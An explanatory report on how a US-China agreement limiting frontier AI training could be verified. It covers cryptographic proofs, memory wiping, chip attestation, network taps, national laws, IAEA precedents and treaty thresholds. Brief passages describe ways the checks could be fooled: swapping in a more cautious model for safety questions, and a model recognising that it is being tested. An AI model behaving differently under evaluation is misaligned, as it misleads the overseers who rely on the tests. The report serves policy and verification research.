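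A proof also covers only the computation described by its equations. Today's systems usually prove that a version of the model converted to whole numbers was run correctly, but customers may use a different version. Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which the Prover keeps the size and design of a large model but chooses weights that make it behave like a tiny one. The proof is valid, but the Prover has done almost none of the computation that the model's size implies. An operator could use this to claim that its chips were busy with a large model while most of them did something else.

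### Clearing a cluster's memory

Even if every declared job is genuine, a cluster may also contain a model that the Prover has not declared. A proof of secure erasure could show that there is no room for one. The Verifier sends enough random data to fill the cluster's memory and then asks for it back. Random data cannot be compressed, so a cluster that returns all of it must have overwritten nearly everything else in its memory.

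A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory on its AI chips. If random data fill 630 gigabytes, the remaining 10 cannot hold a model with 100 billion weights, which takes up 50 gigabytes even at 4 bits per weight. At 100 gigabytes a second, a typical speed for a server's network connections, the data would take about six seconds to send to the server and another six to send back.

The machine could move the hidden model to a disk or another computer during the test, so the Verifier would have to fill every kind of storage within reach or watch the connections with network taps. Baker and colleagues mention the technique only as something that taps might make possible. It would be most useful just before a declared job, because the Verifier could then account for everything loaded into the cluster afterwards. It could not show that a state had destroyed a forbidden model, since a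 copy might exist elsewhere.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

The Verifier can use commitments to check that the model the public uses is the same one that was trained and tested for safety. The trusted cluster tests only weights whose hash matches that of the training run's last checkpoint. Later, the Verifier picks random answers recorded by a network tap at the data centre and re-runs them with the tested weights. If the service has been using another model, the answers will not match.

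This would fix a weakness of tests run through a website, where the operator can switch models without the tester knowing. It would also catch honest companies that serve a compressed copy to save money, so they would have to declare that copy and submit it for testing. Commitments would also have to cover the surrounding software. Baker and colleagues point out that a Prover could write code that sends questions about safety to a more cautious model, making the main model look safer than it is.

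A trusted cluster could also provide a second check on confidential tests run on protected chips, like those in the British pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. It would use different machines and different questions, in case someone had broken the chips' protection.

If the questions are secret, a rival could write ones that extract valuable information from the Prover's model, or set a test that no model could pass. The software on the cluster can address the first risk by letting the tests query the model but not read its weights, and by releasing only the verdict. The second is harder to address, because a verdict of "fail" alone gives the Prover nothing specific to dispute. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of the checks so that outsiders can look for flaws, while keeping others secret.

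Confidentiality also weakens the tests. Evaluators normally follow up a strange answer with new questions, but a program written in advance can do this only if its programmers foresaw the answer. Human evaluators could work inside the secure site, but they would carry away some of what they saw unless they were kept isolated. An AI evaluator could ask its own follow-up questions, and the two sides could wipe its memory afterwards. In 2025, Baker and colleagues thought it unclear when AI systems would be reliable enough for this.

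None of these arrangements stops a model from recognising that it is being tested, and a secure room may make this easier. If the test questions miss a dangerous ability, the cluster will report a pass even when it runs the test correctly.

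## Can one verification system work with different national laws and hardware?

An American data centre full of Nvidia chips and a Chinese one full of Huawei chips would have to satisfy the same agreement, even though their hardware differs and different laws bind their owners. Both governments would need evidence they could read and believe, which is a technical problem. Each would also need the legal power to demand that evidence from its own companies, and an institution with the expertise to judge it and the authority to act on it.

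Researchers have concentrated on the technical problem. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, do not examine how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home, but they warn that legal and sovereignty problems may hinder verification before technical limits do.

### One claim, two kinds of chip

Two countries can make the same checkable promise with different hardware. For example, "these 8,000 chips ran only approved software in March" means the same thing whoever made the chips, and it is specific enough to check, unlike a broad goal such as "train AI safely". *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers for the Safe AI Forum, examines how to turn the goals of AI governance into concrete, checkable claims. The newsletter Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US &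 China*, recommends that the parties agree on a narrow set of claims and withhold model weights, training and customer data, and unrelated details of their infrastructure.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has published a general model for producing such claims from different devices. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, divide attestation, a device's signed report about itself, into several roles:

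- The attester is the device. It produces evidence, such as signed measurements of its software.
- The appraiser compares the evidence with the correct values and issues a result. The IETF calls this role the verifier, but it is only a checking service, not the Verifier in an international agreement.
- The relying party uses the result to make a decision. Under an AI agreement, this could be a foreign government.
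- The endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches that the device can produce honest evidence.
- The reference value provider, also usually the manufacturer, supplies the correct values.

Nvidia currently acts as appraiser, endorser and reference value provider for its own chips, so a foreign government would have to trust it in all three roles. Separating the roles would let states replace Nvidia in one of them, for instance by running their own appraiser, without designing a new chip.

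The result can reach the foreign government in two ways. In the first, which Birkholz and colleagues compare to a passport, the chip sends its evidence to an appraiser, receives a signed result and presents it to anyone who asks. The second works like an employer's background check. The foreign government receives the evidence and forwards it to an appraiser it trusts. An American operator would probably prefer the passport, because the details of its servers would stay in the United States, while the Chinese government would probably prefer the background check, because it could choose the appraiser. An appraiser run jointly by the two governments might satisfy both sides.

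With the passport method, only the result needs a common format. Nvidia and Huawei could each keep their own kind of evidence, as long as the appraiser understood both. Both companies seem to have chips that can produce the evidence needed. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) explains that Nvidia's Hopper chips can prove their identity and the authenticity of their firmware. Huawei (2025) describes similar features in its Ascend AI chips, including secure boot and a report on each chip's identity and security status. The table shows how evidence from both companies' chips could support the same claim.

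| Part of the claim | Nvidia H100 | Huawei Ascend | Common result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which chip it is | Key that Nvidia fused into the chip | Identity from a protected part of the chip | Entry in the chip registry |
| What software it started with | Signed measurements of firmware | Signed measurement report | Approved or not approved |
| Whether the software has changed since | Repeated checks | Continuous measurement of key files | Time of the last successful check |
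| How much capacity it has | 1 H100-equivalent | Speed in an agreed test | Number of H100-equivalents |

A site with 6,000 H100s and 5,000 Huawei chips that were 60% as fast would then report 9,000 H100-equivalents, all running approved software.

A common format would not make the evidence equally reliable. The description of the Ascend chips comes from Huawei itself. The company still lists confidential computing for whole clusters as future work, and much the same gap limits Nvidia's chips. Both sides would also have to agree on which software to approve, and an American regulator might reject firmware that a Chinese one accepts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers confidential computing good enough today for checks on low-sensitivity work at a limited scale. Extremely sensitive work would need serious investment in more secure data centres.

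The standards are also unfinished. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* includes proposals for reusable results from mixed hardware and for a standard way to supply correct values. Despite political rivalry, engineers from companies including Microsoft, Intel and Huawei wrote the IETF's model together.

### Devices that both sides can trust

The weak point in these checks is their reliance on the manufacturer's word. Businesses face a milder version of this problem. CNCF (2025), a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, notes that attestation on Intel and AMD processors ties customers to those companies, and asks whether customers could become less dependent on them without losing security. Birkholz and colleagues mention that an organisation with many devices can narrow the trust required by running its own endorser, which vouches only for the devices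 it owns. Two states could adapt this by creating a joint endorser that vouched only for devices both had inspected, so that even a genuine Nvidia chip would fail the check if inspectors had never seen it.

Joint inspection has to address the Verifier's fear that a device will give false reports and the Prover's fear that it will be used to spy. The Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, dealt with both. As Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) describe in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, the observed country could inspect the aircraft before a flight to confirm that it carried only the agreed sensors, with the agreed resolution. The observed country could also supply the aircraft itself. A Prover could similarly check that a power meter took no more readings per second than the agreement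 allowed, or build the meter and let the Verifier inspect it.

Open designs would make such inspections easier, because specialists from both countries could study the plans in advance. But someone could still alter a device in the factory, so inspectors also need to check that the devices match the published design. Random selection can help with this. One side builds the devices to the agreed design and delivers them. After delivery, the other side randomly chooses which to take apart and which to install.

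Dismantling a random sample of devices protects the Verifier better than the Prover, so the Prover has more reason to insist on building the devices or controlling everything they send out. Suppose the Prover makes 100 meters and the Verifier dismantles 20 at random. If the Prover altered ten, the Verifier has about a 90% chance of opening at least one of them. If the Prover altered only one, the chance falls to 20%, but one false meter would hide only a small part of the site's work. If the Verifier makes the meters instead and the Prover dismantles 20, the Prover has an 80% chance of missing a single meter with a hidden transmitter, and that one meter might be enough to leak valuable secrets.

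Some methods need less shared trust. The network tap in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* lets each side use its own processor, and a Verifier can re-run sampled work on computers it chose. These methods would also work with any brand of AI chip, although exact re-runs require reproducing that chip's rounding.

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and shared protocols particularly suitable for joint research between rivals. They compared areas of AI safety research by how likely cooperation was to advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner the chance to do harm. A partner could still plant a backdoor in jointly developed equipment. There is a precedent in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet scientists took measuring equipment to each other's nuclear test sites.

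### What governments can already demand

China's binding rules mostly apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that some of these companies must file their services with the authorities and complete a security assessment before launch. Regulators can also inspect training data and algorithms to review how a company made its model. The rules may not cover models that a company uses only internally, or models whose weights it only publishes, since publishing weights may not count as providing a service. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 asks developers to check safety during training, but it is guidance and gives outside evaluators no right to be present.

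According to Kurtz and Krawiecka's *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 added AI provisions and extended the law's reach abroad.

The US government's strongest powers concern exports. It licenses exports of advanced chips, and in 2026 it used export law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back*, calls this a de facto licensing regime for models. It lets officials restrict who may use a model but gives them no general right to see how an American company trains one.

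An export licence can also put an outside overseer in a foreign data centre. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) discloses that the consultancy is the Commerce Department's approved security consultant for a group of AI chips at KAUST, a Saudi university. The firm wants this oversight to become a regular part of AI exports, which would bring it business. Even so, the arrangement shows that a host country may accept a private inspector in order to get chips.

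In the United States, federal testing of AI models is voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release, for classified tests that focus on cyberattacks. The Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* notes that no federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Bills that would change this were still before Congress in early December.

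Several states have gone further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has the first state law to require annual independent audits, though Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that these start only in 2028.

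The EU's AI Act covers more of a model's development. Article 53 requires technical documentation and information about training data. Article 55 adds safety tests and incident reports for the most capable models. Under Article 92, the European Commission can conduct its own evaluation of a model and request access to it through a programming interface or its source code. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power in August 2026 to enforce these duties with fines.

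The table shows where each rule applies and what an international body could take from it.

| Rule | Stage of the supply chain | Status in December 2026 | What an international body could reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI rules | Training data, models, applications | In force for public services | Filings, power to inspect training data |
| US chip export licences | Chip factories, chips, data centres abroad | In force | Records of chips, owners and customers |
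| US tests before release | Models | Voluntary | Test methods, secure facilities |
| California's SB 53 | Models, including internal use | In force | Safety frameworks, incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Models | From 1 January 2027 | Incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Models | From the start of 2027, audits from 2028 | Independent audits |
| EU AI Act | Training data, models | In force | Technical documentation, power to test |

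Kurtz and Krawiecka call the European, American and Chinese approaches fundamentally incompatible. They are rightly concerned about companies that have to obey all three. But under an international agreement, the laws could differ in most respects as long as each government could obtain the same few facts. For instance, China could get a list of training data through its power of inspection, and the EU could get it from technical documentation. The US government would need a new law or the developer's consent.

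The larger difficulty is that these rules mostly help to check declared models. None gives outsiders the power to establish what every chip in an American or Chinese data centre is doing, or to search for hidden sites. The EU's Act also exempts military and national-security uses. Most of the rules start from the company's own account, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that this does not replace verification by outsiders.

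A government that can demand information may still be unable to share it. China's Data Security Law, for example, forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. Trade-secret rules create similar problems elsewhere. Each party would therefore have to pass a law allowing a named body to receive the agreed evidence. Legislators would probably accept this more readily if the evidence was a signed result about one narrow claim rather than a company's files.

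### National accounts and independent checks

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks a country's own accounts of its nuclear material. Its standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, requires the state to run an accounting system. Plant operators record what they receive, process and ship, and a national authority collects the records and reports to the IAEA. Inspectors then compare the reports with the plant's books and make their own measurements, while seals and cameras monitor the material between visits. The agreement requires the IAEA to take account of how well the national system works, so good national records can reduce the number of inspections but never replace them.

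*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a similar structure, with an international agency above national regulators. For chips, the parallel is fairly close. A national registry would count the country's chips and send its totals to the agency, whose inspectors would check a random sample of sites.

The nuclear reporting timetable would be too slow for AI, however. States report changes in their stocks of nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur, so the IAEA might not learn of a transfer on 1 March until 30 April. In those 60 days, at the rate used earlier, 100,000 H100s could perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the training cap in the example of the state with 100,000 chips. A registry for large clusters would need reports within days.

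The accounts would also cover only part of the problem, because they would not work for models. Stock accounts work for nuclear material because a plant that ships ten kilograms has ten kilograms less, but a developer can copy a model's weights and still have the original.

The IAEA has also never had to account for all the nuclear material in the United States or China, the two countries that matter most to an AI agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises both as nuclear-weapon states, and the five states with that status accept routine safeguards only at facilities they volunteer.

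Argentina and Brazil may offer a better model for rivals. In 1991 they created a joint agency that sends each country's inspectors to the other's nuclear sites. The IAEA uses the agency's work but still draws its own conclusions. A similar agency for the United States and China would give each side direct evidence about the other, while an international body could reassure everyone else.

### Expertise without authority

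No national accounting system for AI exists yet, and it is unclear who would run one. The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both Washington and Beijing, where the people who know how to test advanced models rarely have the power to make decisions about them.

In the United States, most of the government's testing expertise is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others let CAISI evaluate their models, but it can neither require evaluations nor block a release. Politics has also disrupted its work. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing evaluations. CAISI's annual budget is $15 million, according to Delo, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart.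 The National Nuclear Security Administration has evaluated Anthropic's models under top-secret conditions since 2024, but only for nuclear and radiological risks.

China has stronger regulators but no central evaluator. The Cyberspace Administration controls filings, while other ministries handle industrial policy, planning and security. CAISI's nearest equivalent is a network called the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its creation. Several of its members test models, but the association itself does not. Delo adds that many of China's best specialists work at institutes that cannot require companies to open their most advanced models or internal logs.

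A formal agreement to talk does not fill these gaps. The Asia Society says that diplomats and security officials led the first government talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, and that the talks did not continue under the next American president. The incident channel that the two countries agreed on in September 2026 was still not working in mid-November, according to VOA, and officials relied mostly on direct contact between senior figures. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who staffs each end of the channel.

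Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. These would depend on the missing institutions to different degrees. Oversight, which includes audits, inspections and interviews, needs little new technology, but it needs legal access and trained staff whose findings the other side takes seriously. The United States and China could start by auditing their own companies, though neither would learn much about the other that way.

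Cryptographic proofs require less from institutions, because Chinese officials could check a proof about an American model without entering an American laboratory. The US government would still have to require the developer to commit to its records in advance, and proofs of large training runs still take far too much computation. Infrastructure, such as attesting chips, network taps and meters, could cover large amounts of computing, but both governments would have to trust the devices and have the power to install them in private data centres.

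No single approach fits both countries' laws and institutions today. Shih and colleagues stress that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need more testing involving authorities and industry. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) favours the more modest "AI safety in parallel". Separate national work might build some of the missing expertise, but each government would have to take the other's word for what it had done.

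### Pax Silica and China's objection

Allies are meanwhile building their own system. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group that aims to secure the AI supply chain. On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. In the text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories promise to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure and to cooperate in enforcing their own rules. They also plan five working groups, including ones on supply chains and security hubs.

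Some of this could help with verification. The signatories include the home countries of all three makers of high-bandwidth memory, so their combined records could show where nearly every stack went. But Taiwan and the Netherlands did not sign, which leaves out TSMC's main factories and ASML. The practical work is also at an early stage. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports on a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama and a proposed $250 million fund, and raises questions about how the group will pay for its commitments and monitor them.

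An agreement between rivals would differ from Pax Silica mainly in that it would check its own members. Pax Silica's members want to keep technology away from what their declaration, which does not name China, calls "hostile actors". If all nine of America's partners confirmed that the United States had respected a training cap, China would have little reason to believe them, and the declaration gives it no way to check for itself.

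China objects to the group itself. The day after the signing, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said there should be "no drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings", as Tseng (2026) reports in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*. When the State Department launched Pax Silica, it said the aim was to reduce dependence on coercive suppliers, not to isolate any country. Beijing prefers to work through the United Nations and bodies it leads, including a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. If a verification agency grew out of either camp, the other would distrust it from the start.

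War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out that a real system for verifying an agreement between the United States and China would depend on other states that host AI chips and cloud services. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, for example, could hold records of chips that American companies own and Chinese customers rent. As members of Pax Silica, both countries have promised to help protect such technology from rivals. To support mutual verification, they would also have to let a body that includes China check their records.

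## How would the layers fit together in one agreement?

Baker and colleagues sort verification methods into six layers, each a set of similar methods that together could check all four claims behind an agreement: that declarations are accurate, that declared models follow the rules, that known data centres have no unreported large-scale uses, and that nobody is hiding chips. A layer that worked perfectly could verify an agreement alone, but none is likely to, which is why there are several.

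| Layer | How it would check the four claims | What it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of each job for the first three; chips that refuse forbidden work for hidden sites | Features that a state cannot defeat unnoticed, perhaps millions of new chips | Basic versions on sale, probably not secure against a state |
| Network taps | Traffic records for accuracy and unreported use; tests on trusted chips for the rules; chip tracking or locked servers for hidden sites | Devices that both sides have inspected; redesigned parts for full coverage | Early pilots |
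| Analogue sensors | Power readings for unreported use; re-runs for accuracy; the same tests and tracking for the rest | Sensors in data centres, trusted clusters | Laboratory experiments |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff on any of the four | The host's consent, protection for informants | Could start at short notice |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers on any of the four | Access to the right staff | Could start at short notice |
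| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted messages on any of the four | Agencies with sources in the rival state | In use |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but most of those answers remain theoretical. The researchers expect states to be able to get around the chip and instrument layers until research makes substantial progress. Funding for that research has been modest. Grants for flexHEGs, the sealed guarantee processors, came to $4.1 million in 2024, and funders announced another $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms in 2025.

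### Could several layers fail at once?

Six layers give much better protection if they fail independently. Suppose each has a 50% chance of catching a particular violation. If the layers are independent, the violation escapes all six one time in 64. But if the three layers that rely on people always succeed or fail together, and so do the two kinds of outside instrument, the Verifier has only three independent chances to catch the violation, and it escapes one time in eight.

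Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but there are several reasons to doubt this. A small, loyal and closely watched team could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and human spies at once. Network taps and analogue sensors both rely on the same trusted chips to test a model's properties, so a flaw in those chips would weaken both layers. Chips that refuse forbidden work would help with hidden sites only after someone had found the chip factories and older clusters, probably through human sources and satellite images. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this reliance makes the method only partly independent.

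Suppliers are another common weakness. If a Verifier re-runs work on the same type of chip as the Prover, both chips may have the same hidden flaw. Baker and colleagues suggest asking the Prover to convert its code to run on other hardware, or building the rest of the trusted cluster from parts the Verifier trusts.

Access may be the largest problem, because every layer except national intelligence needs the host government's cooperation. That government could disable most of the system in a day by expelling the inspectors, but the other parties would notice, and they could all agree in advance to treat refusing access as a violation.

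But the layers also protect each other. A state that wants to tamper with chips needs people to do it, and any of them might reveal it. An expert with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally learn of a change to an existing design, because the software requires several people to approve it. A government that controlled the manufacturer could presumably relax those procedures, but doing so would involve still more people.

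### A neutral data centre or resident inspectors

Two reports from 2025 combine these methods in quite different ways. In July, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, published a scheme designed to survive four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency.
- Algorithms improve quickly.
- Armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
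- A treaty may have to cover that secret work too.

Under their scheme, data centres would produce cryptographic commitments to their code, data and results. The Prover would later open the committed files inside a neutral data centre that both sides had built and secured, where software would check them against the rules and release only the verdict. Chips with confidential computing could produce the commitments, or new network equipment in guarded enclosures could do so by hashing all the traffic. States could use both methods at once, so that if one were broken, the other would still work. Both methods would still depend on the neutral data centre and the hardware inspections, so a failure in either of these would undermine both methods.

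Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could do so after five years of serious effort. They think states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a joint project, but could verify rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited extent even after five years. The scheme is strongest for sites that the Verifier knows about. It relies mainly on satellites and intelligence to find hidden sites, and small ones are more useful for cheating under the first pessimistic assumption.

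In November, researchers at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with more emphasis on physical control. To halt progress towards AI far more capable than people, it would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total computation. The run could use only approved techniques, and could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had agreed in writing.

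States would have 120 days to gather every cluster larger than sixteen H100-equivalents into declared sites. They would update a register of these clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only this one requires states to gather chips into monitored sites.

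The MIRI draft also mentions a more gradual timetable that would start with sites of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and add those above 10,000 over the next 30 days. Inspectors could then begin with the sites that are easiest to find, but a dishonest state would have more time to hide the smaller ones.

### From 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP

Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison includes three other proposals that set thresholds: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The table compares them with the MIRI draft. The last two state their cluster limits in FLOP per second, which the table converts to H100s.

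| Proposal | Bans training above | Licenses or monitors training above | Bans clusters above | Licenses or monitors clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | No limit | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No threshold | No limit | No threshold |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |

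Miotti and Aguirre would ban the same training runs, but they set very different limits on clusters. Miotti's largest permitted cluster would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so a developer would hit the cluster limit long before the training limit. Aguirre's largest permitted cluster could reach that total in under ten months.

MIRI's researchers chose a low threshold partly to allow for better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the thousandfold gap between 10^24 and 10^27 equals a little over six years of progress. They also expect that the threshold will need to change. Under their draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could lower it immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a council approved it, and the United States and China could each veto that approval.

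Any threshold also needs a rule for counting operations. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers might argue that each operation should count as half. The MIRI draft counts the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

### One rule from start to finish

A much simpler agreement would require states to declare every training run above 10^25 FLOP. The MIRI draft includes a similar requirement at the second of six stages toward a full treaty, when the United States and China would notify each other of major runs.

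If a rule required only a declaration, the Verifier could skip most testing of what a model can do, but it would still have to check smaller jobs, because a state could report one run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP as two runs of 6 × 10^24. States would therefore have to keep confidential records of all large jobs, and training that continued from an earlier model would have to count towards the same total.

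Suppose a state honestly declares that ten thousand H100s will perform a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP from 1 March. At the rate used earlier, this takes 35 days. The state commits to its code and data at the start and to 10,000 checkpoints during the run. Network taps record hashes of the data that enter the site, and a power meter detects the pattern of power use typical of training. The chips' records should add up to 8.4 million chip-hours. A trusted cluster of a thousand H100s then repeats 300 of the 10,000 segments, which takes about 11 days. If everything matches, the Verifier has good evidence by the middle of April that the declaration was true. It cannot be certain, because if 1% of the segments were false, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them one time in 20.

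Now suppose the state performs the same run but declares that the chips were serving a chatbot. The power readings would probably be the first sign of a false declaration, unless the operator had disguised the training. The network taps would also have recorded very little outgoing text for such a busy service. If the state sent out invented answers to fill the gap, re-running a sample with the declared chatbot would expose them. Technicians with confidential access to the declaration would know it was false, and any of them might report it.

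Splitting the run in two would be harder to detect, because each half is real training and its power use, traffic and chip-hours would all match what was declared. However, the second half would start from trained weights. If both governments had helped to generate random starting weights for every new model, the second half would fail the check on its first segment. The Verifier would have to check the first segment of every run, since a random sample of segments would probably not include it.

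The state might instead claim that the chips were not doing AI work. Baker and colleagues point out that some such claims are easy to check. For example, anyone can verify the results of cryptocurrency mining quickly and with near certainty. Other claims are implausible, such as an AI company's report that it used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

Detecting an undeclared run at a known site requires different evidence. If the state runs a real chatbot on 60% of the chips and trains on the rest, it reaches 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in about 88 days. Every chatbot answer that the Verifier re-runs will match, so the Verifier has to detect the training from the missing 40% of chip-hours or from unexplained power use. Even the best power accounting could miss hidden work equal to about 6% of the chips' maximum speed. That is about 15% of the training speed assumed here, enough to pass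 10^25 FLOP in six and a half months.

The agreement would be least certain to detect a run at a hidden site. The site would have no taps or sensors, and the chips' security features would help only if the chips refused to run without permission, a feature that still needs research. The Verifier would have to notice that ten thousand chips were missing from the registry, hear from an informant or an intelligence agency, or recognise the building in a satellite image. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a well-hidden site of this size, and it could finish the run in just over a month. For now, a rule at 10^25 FLOP would be much easier to verify at known data centres than across a whole country.

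### Resolving a false alarm

Suppose that seven of the 300 repeated segments in the honest run do not match. Hardware faults normally cause mismatches in about 1% of segments, or three in this case. An honest run would produce seven or more mismatches about 3% of the time, so a Verifier that checked a hundred honest runs a year should expect about three such cases.

Baker and colleagues recommend escalating in steps. The Verifier would first ask for an explanation, ideally through a standing commission of experts like those used in arms control. The trusted cluster could rerun the seven segments in about six hours. If they matched the second time, the fault was probably in the trusted cluster. If not, the operator could produce its repair logs, and the Verifier could draw another 300 segments to see whether the high failure rate continued.

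If doubts remained, the two sides could let the trusted cluster report more than a pass or a fail. They could then let more people read the disputed files, starting with the Prover's own employees and turning to foreign inspectors only if necessary. Letting foreign inspectors read the files would give up the confidentiality that the system is meant to protect.

In an emergency, the Verifier could demand that the state switch off the site during the investigation. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price Baker and colleagues assume for an H100, ten thousand idle chips would cost about $480,000 a day. Frequent false alarms would soon make the agreement unpopular with the companies that had to pay. But a Verifier that accepted every excuse would let a state build up a large violation from many small anomalies. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings.

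Confirming a violation may not establish who was responsible. A government could blame a company, and a cloud provider could blame its customer. Baker and colleagues propose requiring governments and cloud providers to report violations in their territory or on their machines. If a government or provider failed to report a violation it could reasonably have detected, the others would have grounds to consider it complicit.

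### Pilots and timetables

Companies have begun to test parts of such a system on real hardware. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that the hardware engineering firm is building on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, the method that checks a model's answers by recreating its random choices. Amodo's engineers are also working on power analysis and ways to wipe a cluster's memory.

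The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site with racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the verification methods, has authority over the test plan and publishes its findings, including negative ones. This independence is valuable because in much of the earlier research the inventors of a method also played the role of the cheater. Amodo's article does not give results from either project.

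Both projects are much smaller than the system in the worked example, which has to monitor ten thousand chips. Baker and colleagues recommend that developers run pilots first, then invite the best available attackers, such as intelligence agencies, to try to break the devices, and only then manufacture them in large numbers. The table gives published estimates for the main parts of a system.

| Part of the system | Estimated time | Source |
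|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Short notice | Baker and colleagues |
| Gathering chips into declared sites | 120 days | MIRI draft |
| Devices outside the chip, such as network equipment | Several months at best | Harack and colleagues |
| Developing chip features that resist secret attacks by a state | 2 to 5 years | MIRI draft |
| Getting those features into use | About 4 more years with new chips, or 1 to 2 by altering old ones | MIRI draft |
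| Verifying rules on computing in data centres | Within 5 years | Harack and colleagues |

These estimates all assume that governments want the system and will pay for it. Harack and colleagues thought devices outside the chip could be developed quickly because they do not need the most advanced manufacturing, so rivals could make them together in older factories. They also warned that nobody knew how hard it would be to install network equipment at scale. A year after their report, Amodo was still working on a pilot for one rack, so the focused effort the report described does not seem to have begun.

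### Inspectors and switched-off chips

An agreement could start before the technology was ready if states accepted more intrusive checks. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to chips. Other industries offer precedents for this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses cannot operate without a government inspector on site. The IAEA supplements its inspections with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals around the world.

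Resident inspectors could replace some of the unfinished hardware. They could count chips by hand, guard the seals on servers and check that nobody bypassed network taps. They could not see whether a server was training a model, so the draft would also allow limits on the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections than inference did, so slow cables would let chips answer users' questions but make it impractical to train a large model across them. Better methods of distributed training would weaken this check, and the draft would restrict research on them.

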